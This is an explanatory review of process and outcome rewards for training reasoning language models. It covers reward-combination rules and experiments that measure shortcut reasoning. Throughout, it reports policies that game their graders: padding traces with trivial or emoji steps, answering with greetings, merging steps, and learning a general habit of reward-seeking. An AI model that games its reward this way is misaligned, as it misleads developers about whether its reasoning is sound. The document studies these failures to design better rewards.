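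Suppose that the eight responses in the earlier example are typical of the base policy, and that only correct answers with sound reasoning earn the true reward. The outcome reward is then a reasonable proxy, with a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward. But a policy that learned to always take the shortcut would raise the outcome reward from 0.625 to 1 and lower the true reward from 0.25 to 0, which is reward hacking by this definition. A grader that wrongly accepts one of the three shortcuts raises the correlation to 0.75, and a perfect grader raises it to 1. On this view, a process reward can be useful even if it can still be hacked.

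The correlation holds only for the base policy's behaviour and may break down as training changes that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the true improvement, and that a stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty.

Developers already use a penalty like this when they train models on human feedback. It compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend instead comparing how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. They report less reward hacking with this version in four realistic settings, including traffic control and training on human feedback. But a penalty also holds back a reasoning model whose behaviour is changing because it is learning to solve harder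 problems.

### Learning faster and learning the right thing

Advocates also argue that process rewards make learning more efficient. When a long trace fails, a process reward can show which step was at fault, which an outcome reward doesn't do. This argument is separate from the one about shortcuts and would matter even if every right answer came from sound reasoning.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) challenges the efficiency argument. It proves that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes needs at most moderately more data than learning from step scores. In the paper's setting, a developer has traces from an earlier policy, each with a single total score. The developer fits a function that scores every step, so that the step scores in each trace add up as closely as possible to its known total. Any algorithm that needs step scores can then use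 these estimates.

Let V(π) be the true total reward that a policy π can expect, and V̂(π) the total according to the estimated step scores. With high probability, and ignoring constant factors,

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of traces, |R| the number of candidate scoring functions and δ the probability that the bound fails. The coverage C is the largest ratio of how often π takes a given step in a given situation to how often the earlier policy took it.

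If many traces pass through the same situation, the data will combine its earlier and later steps in different ways, so errors that cancel in one trace will show up in another. For example, an estimate that is 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next still matches the total for that trace, but the errors will show up in traces that combine those steps with different ones. Jia and colleagues use this to prove that coverage of individual steps is enough, which is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole traces. If a policy is twice as likely as the earlier one to make each of ten independent choices, the ratio is 2 for any one choice but 1,024 for the whole sequence.

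The saving largely disappears for a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each situation consists of all the text so far, so two traces that diverge never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues make this point about DPO, a method for training on preferences between responses, and note that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole traces. Their theorem is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning traces than the paper's title might suggest.

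The theorem also assumes that the outcome label is the sum of the true step rewards, and this assumption matters more for shortcuts. In the baker problem, that label would be 3 for the sound trace and 1 for the one with cancelling errors, or the same numbers scaled down, whereas an RLVR program gives both traces a reward of 1. The theorem's labels already reflect the unsound steps and leave out only where they are. RLVR's labels are identical for the two traces, so no amount of data could recover the difference from them.

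Jia and colleagues say one attraction of process supervision is that it can correct an agent that makes mistakes midway and still reaches the right answer. Their equivalence result doesn't cover that case, so it is no objection to using process rewards against shortcuts. But the result does make it harder to infer that process rewards remove shortcuts from the fact that they train better models, since a model may improve simply because it gets more detailed feedback about the same goal.

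A second theorem in the paper is less encouraging for process rewards. One popular way to score a step without human labels is to have some policy finish the solution many times from that point and count how often it gets the right answer. The step's advantage is how much taking it changes the expected success. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage, for any policy, is a valid process reward, meaning that the policy that maximises it also maximises the original outcome reward. Rewarding each step with the expected success itself can lead to a worse policy.

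Scoring each step by how much it raises the chance of earning the outcome reward is what a developer would want if that reward is the right goal. But if shortcuts earn the outcome reward, the step scores will reward them too. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question has a 25% chance of success, then writes that the longest option is usually right, and its chance rises to 60%. That step has an advantage of +0.35, although the developer wants to discourage such reasoning. To remove the shortcut, the grader needs information about whether the reasoning is sound, which the final answers don't contain.

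### Measuring what training selects for

A developer who introduces a gated reward will want to know whether it makes shortcuts less common, and why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for such questions called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, where a trait can be any feature of a model's behaviour, such as taking a particular shortcut. The paper verifies the framework in experiments across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework is meant to replace largely qualitative arguments about what training will favour with measurements that people on different sides can compare.

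The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, shows how a pressure of this kind can be expressed as a number. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to both learning algorithms and natural selection. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and relative performance, which is positive if individuals with the trait do better than others. The second is the change in the trait itself, with frequencies held fixed.

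In the example of eight responses, the trait value is 1 for a response that took the shortcut and 0 for one that didn't, and the advantage is the measure of performance. The covariance between them is +0.29 under the outcome reward and −0.22 under the gated reward with a perfect grader. If one update multiplied each response's probability by 1 plus a tenth of its advantage, the share of shortcuts would rise from 37.5% to 40.4% under the outcome reward and fall to 35.3% under the gated one. With a grader that accepts one of the three shortcuts, the covariance is only −0.03, so the share would barely move. A developer could notice this weak covariance from a single batch, long before the number of shortcuts had visibly changed.

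This calculation simplifies real training. An update that reinforces one response also changes how the model answers other problems, so a shortcut can spread to tasks where it never earned a reward. A trait can also have a positive covariance with reward without helping to earn it. If the three shortcut responses also happened to be the shortest, brevity would appear to be under the same pressure as the shortcut. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* instead argues that training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes the pattern to be selected. How common the pattern was likely to be beforehand also matters.

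The premise that graders stay reliable may fail if a policy learns a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, rather than a separate shortcut for each kind of problem. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours such reward-seeking reasoning over behaviour that earns reward without reasoning about it. In the model, more varied training tasks favour reward-seeking, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it was very unlikely at the start. If real training works in the same way, a gated reward could remove the shortcuts that the grader recognises while reinforcing the habit that finds new ones.

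To measure the pressure on a trait, researchers also have to identify which responses have it. They can find a miracle step by reading the trace. To detect a shortcut that the policy never writes down, they need a different test, such as removing the suspected cue from the problem and checking whether the answer changes.

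## How steps are scored and the scores turned into a reward

To build a process reward, a developer decides what a step's score should measure, then picks a rule that turns the scores in a trace into one reward. A poor choice at either stage can let the model earn reward through a shortcut, even if the grader works as designed.

### Where step scores come from

The most direct source of step scores is human judgement. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI had annotators mark each step of model-written solutions as good, neutral or bad, and published the labels as the PRM800K dataset. A PRM trained on these labels predicts whether a careful reader would accept the step. Careful annotators are expensive to hire, and fewer people qualify as the problems get harder.

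In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampled continuations. A second model finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step's soft score is the fraction of these continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard score is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. They used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on the hard scores. Training the small model Mistral-7B on this PRM's step rewards raised its accuracy on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark from 28.6% to 33.0%. Its accuracy rose to 31.3% when the rewards came from a learned model that scored only whole solutions.

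A third method needs no step labels of any kind. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model π to predict whether a response y has the right answer, but defines the prediction in an unusual way, as the log ratio between the probability that π gives the response and the probability that a fixed reference model gives it:

log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so this score splits into one term per step. If π gives a step a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.1, its score is log 2, or about +0.69. PRIME, a training method that builds on this idea, keeps updating the scoring model on the policy's latest responses, using only their outcome labels (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). A related method, *GRPO-VPS*, uses no scoring model and instead measures how the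 policy's own confidence in the correct answer changes along the trace.

Developers can also have a general-purpose language model judge the trace against a rubric, a list of things to look for. Yuan and colleagues' process reward works this way. A rubric can name the errors that matter for a particular problem, and a developer can read the judge's reasons, whereas a PRM gives only a number.

In formal mathematics, a program can check the reasoning. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The proof is both the reasoning and the result, so a response can't have a correct result and an invalid proof. The formal statement being proved may still fail to capture what the developer meant, and the checker doesn't check informal notes the policy writes before the proof. Most problems people give to reasoning models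 have no formal version.

### A step's chance of success and its validity

Human annotators, judges with a suitable rubric and proof checkers assess whether a step is valid, while scores from sampled continuations, implicit rewards and the policy's confidence depend on whether the step leads to the right answer.

In the baker problem, the faulty trace contains the steps 3 × 12 = 34 and then 34 − 6 = 30. The second step is wrong, but it gives the correct number of remaining rolls. Nearly every continuation will divide 30 by 5 and answer 6. The wrong step therefore gets the highest score in the trace, with a soft score close to 1 and a hard score that is almost certainly 1.

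Hard scores are especially lenient. If a model recovers from an invalid step 20% of the time, the step has an 83% chance of being labeled 1, because only one of eight continuations has to succeed. Hard scores are also too harsh on difficult problems. A valid step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time is labeled 0 about two-thirds of the time.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of the labels matters. They trained process reward models (PRMs) from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources, then gave them two tests. In ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. In the other test, the PRM picks the best of eight responses, and its score is how often the chosen response has the right answer.

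| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having less than a third of the data, and the worst at picking responses. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, it found the first error in 30% of flawed solutions and passed 86% of sound ones, compared with 12% and 54% for the PRM trained on sampled continuations.

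Zhang, Zheng and colleagues say the reversal arises because best-of-8 counts a right answer as a success whatever the reasoning, which gives an advantage to PRMs that tolerate unsound reasoning. The differences in that column are small, and a majority vote among the eight responses beat every PRM, at 66.2%. But the result is a warning that choosing a grader by how well it picks right answers can favour graders that let shortcuts through.

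They also tried keeping only the samples for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Implicit rewards have the same limitation, because the scoring model learns from outcome labels alone. It can learn to mark down an arithmetic slip only if slips lead to wrong answers in other traces. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports the surprising result that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, but those labels also came from final answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd's estimate as "anchored to the final target". The estimate is therefore useful for finding where a failed solution went wrong, but poor at finding flaws in a solution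 that reaches the right answer.

### How adding up scores rewards padding

Suppose a trace has three steps, which a PRM scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The policy then adds three steps that are true but useless, such as restating the question, and each scores 0.9. The table shows the reward each version gets under four common rules.

| Rule | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.78 |
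| Product | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the padding more than doubles it, although the bad step is still there. The PRM scored the extra steps correctly, since they are valid. The hack comes entirely from the rule for combining the scores, and would work even if Lean had checked every step. The mean also rises, though it can never exceed 1, and the minimum stays the same. The product falls, which discourages padding but also discourages careful solutions that take more steps.

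Summing the step scores is the default, because reinforcement learning algorithms normally maximise the total reward an agent collects. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, kept this default when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with an outcome reward plus a PRM's score for each step. The model solved 24.9% of MATH problems before this training and 30.6% after training on the outcome reward alone. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data, and training then deteriorated further.

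The policy had learned to write many short steps. In one trace, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps that were just a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but there were so many that the total reached 146. In the main experiments, a right answer added 5 to the reward and each step added its PRM score, so 42 meaningless steps scored at 0.12 each would add more than a right answer.

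### Capping the total with Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two early remedies, which both put a ceiling on the total. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0, 0 and −0.7. Three more steps scored 0.9 don't change the total, and an emoji scored 0.2 lowers it by another 0.7, so the policy can raise the total only by avoiding bad steps.

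Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The two exceptions in a trace of K steps are step K − 1, which keeps its full score, and step K, which gets no process reward because the outcome reward already covers it. The intermediate scores cancel when added, so the process rewards for the whole trace always sum to the first step's score. In the example, the total is 0.9 with or without the padding. The rewards from any later step onwards also sum to that step's own score, so a step gains nothing from what the policy writes after it. Delta doesn't improve the scores themselves, so a trivial step that scores 0.98 still gets more credit than a useful but difficult one that scores 0.7.

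Clip and Delta each stopped the collapse. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward alone. When Gao and colleagues sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most probable next token, the combination scored 28.2% and the outcome reward 27.1%. The combination also improved five other models on nearly every measure. The gains were small, and the PRM's labels came from sampled continuations, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the reasoning behind the right answers became sounder.

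### Rewarding the worst step

When a PRM is used to choose among finished solutions, developers often judge each solution by its lowest step score, as Math-Shepherd did. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should follow the same rule. Their method, PURE, defines the return of step t, meaning the total credit that it receives for itself and what follows, as

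Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

where n is the number of steps and w is the position of the worst one. Every step up to the worst is held responsible for it, because those steps led the policy there. Later steps get no credit or blame.

To use this with existing software, which adds rewards up, PURE first reweights the scores:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The constant T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates the total. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.200. These sum to 0.201, and adding three more steps scored 0.9 raises the total only to 0.203.

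Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three small Qwen models. With ordinary summation, training collapsed by step 25 because the PRM scored opening remarks about how to approach a problem higher than attempts to solve it. Summation therefore reinforced the remarks even in failed solutions, and the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% at the start.

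With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3% using the PRM alone, compared with 48.3% using outcome rewards alone. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of outcome rewards in about 30% as many training steps. A mixture that added outcome rewards for one problem in ten reached 53.3%. Nearly all of the mixture's lead over outcome rewards came from AMC 2023, a benchmark of 40 problems, where it solved 33 and the outcome-trained model solved 24. The lead was spread more evenly across benchmarks on Qwen2.5-7B, whose average rose from 43.8% to 47.6%. All of these scores are for the best saved version of each model, which makes methods that later collapse look better than they are.

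PURE later collapsed when it relied on the PRM alone. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the outcome reward, recorded but not used for training, dropped sharply at around step 270 while the process reward rose. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Adding steps can't raise the minimum step score, but leaving out difficult ones can. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score couldn't reflect that a harmless greeting was the whole response. Mixing in occasional outcome rewards prevented this collapse.

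Another version of PURE compared each response with the average score per step in its group, and the policy learned to write its whole response as one long step. Any rule that depends on steps creates an incentive to change where they begin and end.

### Scoring the chance that nothing has gone wrong

The minimum takes no account of how the other steps contribute to the answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a rule that derives each step's reward from the probability that the whole trace succeeds. They call it conditional reward modelling. Let h(t) be the probability that step t takes the solution into a state from which it will not reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the trace is still on course after T steps is then

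S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t)).

The rewards add up to log S(T), so maximising their sum means maximising the estimated chance of a right answer. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. If the scores in the padding example stand for 1 − h(t), the rewards for the three steps are −0.11, −0.11 and −1.61, which sum to −1.82. Three more steps at 0.9 lower the total to −2.14. Summing the logarithms applies the product rule from the earlier table while letting the algorithm credit each step separately.

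Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the scoring model on Math-Shepherd's data and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without any outcome reward during reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 48.5% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary PRM, 42.2% for PURE and 43.7% for outcome rewards alone. Adding outcome rewards raised the average to 49.7%. Results on individual benchmarks are noisy. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, adding outcome rewards cut the number solved from 13 to 10. With the ordinary PRM, rewards climbed while the policy filled its responses with repetition and accuracy fell. This didn't happen with conditional rewards.

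This is good evidence against padding, but the method doesn't protect against false positives, where unsound reasoning reaches the right answer. The explicit link to the outcome makes the rewards hard to inflate, but it also means that if a training trace ends in the right answer, the scoring model learns that none of its steps went wrong. It would learn to rate all three lines of the baker's faulty trace as correct, including 3 × 12 = 34.

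### Joining the process reward to the outcome reward

When the correct answer is available, most developers use both outcome and process rewards. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on code generation originally titled *Posterior-GRPO*, tested this with an outcome reward of 1 for passing every test and a process reward between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. The process reward climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the programs stopped improving. A weighted sum is most vulnerable to reward hacking on hard problems, because if every program in a group fails, the outcome rewards are all 0 and the differences in advantage come entirely from the process reward.

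Fan and colleagues therefore paid the process reward only when the program passed. Leaving out a reward for correct formatting, the formula is

R = R_outcome + R_process if the program passes, and R = 0 if it fails.

A softer version that multiplied the process reward by the share of tests passed did worse than the strict gate. With the strict gate, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained on outcome rewards alone and 50.4% before training.

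It isn't clear that better detection of flawed reasoning produced this gain. Fan and colleagues had a language model write improved and damaged versions of the same reasoning, then trained the grader to score the better version higher. They tested it on 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that people had checked. It scored the sound one higher in 62.6% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo reached only 63.7%, so the task is hard, but a grader this weak would miss many shortcuts.

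The gate also differs from one that gives no reward unless the reasoning is sound. Under the formula above, a program that passes by a shortcut still gets a reward of at least 1. It gets less than a well-reasoned program but more than one that fails, so GRPO may keep reinforcing it.

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the outcome reward and the process score into separate advantages, then adds them. It calculates the ordinary GRPO advantage from the outcome rewards of the whole group. It calculates the process advantage only for responses with right answers, by comparing their process scores with one another. Responses with wrong answers get no process advantage.

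In the earlier group of eight responses, two reason soundly, three reach the right answer by a shortcut and three are wrong. The table assumes a perfect grader that gives sound reasoning 1 and shortcuts 0, and compares the resulting advantages.

| Responses | Outcome only | Process added if right | Separate advantages | Outcome × process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound and right | +0.77 | +1.44 | +2.00 | +1.73 |
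| 3 right by shortcut | +0.77 | +0.16 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| 3 wrong | −1.29 | −1.12 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Adding the process reward to the outcome reward still reinforces shortcuts, but less strongly. Computing a separate advantage for each reward leaves shortcuts almost neutral in this group. Only multiplying the two rewards scores shortcuts as failures, because it also removes their outcome reward.

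In Tan and colleagues' experiments, however, multiplication barely improved accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge model that scored reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. On OlympiadBench, accuracy peaked at 46.3% with outcome rewards, 46.7% with multiplied rewards and 51.3% with separate advantages. They argue that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference between them outweighs the differences in reasoning. Multiplication can also reinforce the three shortcuts, because they get an advantage of +0.16 if the judge scores them 0.5 instead of 0. A developer who picks the rule with the best benchmark accuracy may not get the one that penalizes shortcuts most.

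Separate advantages also let the policy keep learning when all its answers are right. The share of responses with an advantage of zero grew from about 40% to 69% during training with outcome rewards alone, but was about 44% with the process advantage. However, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If all eight answers are right and the judge wrongly scores one 0.5 instead of 1, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

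Tan and colleagues tested whether any signal that scored right answers differently from one another would work as well as the judge's scores. Random scores did worse than outcome rewards alone. Rewarding length among right answers took accuracy to 47.0% before it fell to 40.5%, while the judge's scores held it at 49.7% in a matched run, so the content of those scores mattered. The judge also agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of right-answer responses, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the unsound ones it caught. When Tan and colleagues used process scores as the only reward, the policy inflated its responses and accuracy collapsed.

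### Giving each step its own advantage

When applied to whole-trace grades, all of these ways of combining rewards reinforce or discourage every step in a response together. To estimate how often this reinforces bad steps or discourages good ones, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge each step.

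| Final answer | Steps judged | Steps with the wrong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,928 | 350 wrong but rewarded (18.2%) |
| Wrong | 3,252 | 1,622 right but penalised (49.9%) |

The judge considered at least one step wrong in half of the solutions that reached the right answer (194 of 388). A correct step in a failed solution (the second row) may be a dead end that deserves no reward. If the step is useful, it will tend to appear more often in successful solutions, so its rewards and penalties partly average out over many responses. Averaging doesn't correct the reward for a wrong step that reliably leads to the right answer, because outcome rewards reinforce it nearly every time.

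Xie and colleagues' method, Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards, scores each step separately. They had GPT-5 attempt each of about 16,000 problems several times, then compare its right and wrong attempts to write a rubric for each problem. The rubric lists known errors, steps that a good solution should include, and optional extras such as a cross-check. During training, a judge decides which items apply and which step each one concerns. Errors lower that step's score, and the other items raise it. Each type of item has a fixed budget of points, so a long list can't inflate the total.

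Write dₖᵢ for the score of step k in response i. The advantage for every token in that step is

Aᵢ + (dₖᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

where Aᵢ is the response's ordinary outcome advantage, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for step k across the group. Suppose that six of eight answers to the baker problem are right, and that one of the six begins with 3 × 12 = 34 while the other seven responses get the first step right. The outcome advantage of the faulty response is +0.58. If the other seven first steps have equal scores, the faulty one gets an extra −2.65, for a total of −2.07. Training then discourages the wrong multiplication and can still reinforce the correct division later in the same trace.

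The formula compares steps with the same number across responses, so it works best when responses to a problem follow a similar plan. If one response calculates the rolls in step 1 and another restates the question, comparing those steps doesn't reveal much about which is better reasoned. The formula also gives process credit to responses with wrong answers, which Tan and colleagues rule out because they found that it can lead to hacking. Xie and colleagues argue that keeping the rubric scores out of the outcome advantage removes the incentive to game them, but a step that the judge scores too highly still gets a higher total advantage.

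Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method. It reached 69.0% with Rubrics as Rewards, an earlier method that gives each response a single rubric score, and 67.3% with outcome rewards under the DAPO recipe. Merging the rubric and outcome rewards before calculating the advantage lowered the average by only half a point. When steps were not compared with their counterparts in the group, the average fell much further, to 56.8%, and the policy ended up writing its solutions as a single step.

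Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind the right answers, which few of these experiments do. Each model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2025 once. The model trained with step-wise rubrics answered 14 correctly, and an independent judge model found no wrong steps in those solutions. The model trained with a single rubric score answered 12 correctly, but two of those solutions contained wrong steps. This difference is too small to show that step-wise scoring removed unsound reasoning, especially since the untrained model's four correct solutions had no wrong steps either.

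## Experiments in mathematics that compare process and outcome rewards

To test whether process rewards reduce shortcuts, an experimenter would train two policies that differ only in their reward, then count how many of each policy's right answers rest on unsound reasoning. Whoever judges the reasoning should have had no part in the reward. Few published experiments do all of this, and many report only how often the final answer is right. That accuracy is a poor measure of sound reasoning, because it can also rise when a policy learns a better shortcut, gets more detailed feedback or learns from a stronger model.

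### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math word problems in the GSM8K dataset. They measured trace error, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one mistake. For each model, annotators read 200 solutions with right answers, and two people checked each one.

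Training used expert iteration, in which the policy writes 96 solutions to each problem and then learns to imitate the ones that pass a filter. The outcome version kept solutions with right answers. In the process version, the policy wrote 96 candidates for each step, and a process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels picked the best one before the policy wrote the next step. A third version used an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, and kept the solution with the highest score.

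Some policies started from a prompt with five worked examples, and others from fine-tuning on human-written solutions. For every result in the table, a reward model also chose each final solution from 96 attempts at test time. The last row used the PRM for this, and the other rows used an ORM.

| Starting point | Training filter | Trace error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answer | 12.4% | 16.6% |
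| Five examples | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Right answer | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise the contrast between a trace error of 12.4% for outcome-based training and 3.8% for their best process-based method, but those two policies also had different starting points. Among the policies that started from human solutions, the three filters led to almost the same trace error, and the differences are much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. For instance, the 3.8% would be 0.5% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 7.1% if one was enough.

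Selecting one of 96 attempts also makes it harder to see how training changed the policy. For a model fine-tuned on human solutions without reinforcement learning, selecting with an ORM instead of by majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The low figures in the table may therefore be due more to this selection than to the training reward.

The ORM's training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched human judgements of the reasoning on 85% of steps and matched its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that the result may be peculiar to mathematics, and expect process and outcome feedback to differ more in other fields.

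Some of the mistakes they counted were not shortcuts. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The policy multiplied correctly and got 12, but wrote that there are "2 days in a day".

The best-known comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and compared reward models by how well they chose among its attempts. Its PRM chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. With 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, an ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. Because the policy was not trained against the PRM by reinforcement learning, it could not learn to exploit it. Like the best-of-8 test of other PRMs, this comparison counted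 lucky solutions as successes.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does help to explain why process labels work. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label solutions for training small reward models, and compared three kinds of label:

- whether the final answer matched the reference;
- whether the large PRM accepted the solution as a whole;
- which steps the large PRM accepted, up to the first mistake.

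The second kind of label gave noticeably better results than the first. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to more accurate labels for solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. The third kind did better still. It contains the same information as the second for sound solutions, so the extra improvement must come from identifying where flawed solutions go wrong. Process labels therefore helped both by removing false positives and by giving more detailed feedback, and measuring only the total gain can't separate these two effects.

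### Problems whose every step a program can check

In most mathematics experiments, the grader of the reasoning makes mistakes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, largely avoided this by using a program to generate problems with known correct reasoning. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, such as the numbers of elephants and lions in a zoo, with links showing which quantities determine which others. The program fills in the numbers and turns the graph into a word problem. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

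They trained a model of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of such problems, with 2 to 10 operations each. They then used GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested the model on problems with 15 to 20, which it could almost never solve before reinforcement learning. Since the model had seen no other text and the datasets didn't overlap, it couldn't have memorised the test answers.

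The checker splits a solution into steps that each define a quantity. A step is correct if it calculates a quantity in the reference graph, derives it from the same other quantities and gets the same value. The process score R_pv is the share of reference steps that the solution gets right, and extra steps don't affect it. With R_out as the outcome reward, the combined reward is

R = α R_out + (1 − α) R_pv.

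Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tried a strict gate, which gives the outcome reward only if every reference step is right. The table shows how four solutions to a problem with ten reference steps would score under each reward.

| Solution | Outcome only | Mixture, α = 0.2 | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 10 steps right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, 9 steps right | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Right answer, no steps right | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
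| Wrong answer, 9 steps right | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

With this mixture, a lucky guess earns much less than a careful solution that goes wrong at the end. The mixture gave the best balance between accuracy and consistent reasoning, and the strict gate also improved results substantially. Adding process verification raised pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, by 4–5% on the problems with 15 to 20 operations. It also reduced structural errors in the reasoning.

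More frequent feedback can't fully explain these results. The strict gate gives no partial credit and rewards only some of the right answers, so it gives rewards less often than the outcome reward does. There was also no stronger model to learn from, although the reference graphs supply information that final answers lack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a nearly perfect grader can improve reasoning on problems longer than those used in training.

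The experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue is weaker evidence about shortcuts because it used the same check for the test as for the reward. A solution counted as correct in the test only if its answer and every reference step were right, and only the policies with process rewards had trained on this standard. The paper doesn't separately report how many right answers had wrong steps, so the gain could include problems that the outcome-trained policy answered incorrectly. The experiment also excludes the recall of answers from earlier training, a likely source of miracle steps in ordinary models.

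### Judging by the criterion used for training

Using one criterion for both the reward and the test can mislead when the criterion rejects sound reasoning that takes an unexpected form. Suppose two policies each solve half of the problems soundly, but the first follows the reference route in 60% of its sound solutions and the second in 70%. A checker that accepts only that route would score them at 30% and 35%. The second policy would appear to reason better, although it had only learned to follow the expected route more often. This effect is probably small in the synthetic problems, since the model had learned to reason only from solutions in the reference format.

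The criterion may also accept unsound reasoning, which matters more when the grader is a language model. Suppose that 40 of a policy's 100 right answers rest on unsound reasoning and the grader detects 30 of them. Training against the grader might reduce the detectable cases from 30 to 5 but increase the undetectable ones from 10 to 25. An evaluation with the same grader would then show a fall from 30 to 5, although the true number fell only from 40 to 30.

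Evaluating a policy with a different grader from the one used in training helps only to the extent that the two graders make different mistakes. A small grader trained on a large model's grades will share many of the large model's mistakes, so the large model is not a fully independent check on a policy trained with that grader. People can more easily notice what both models miss, but reading proofs is slow and expensive, so researchers usually check only a sample.

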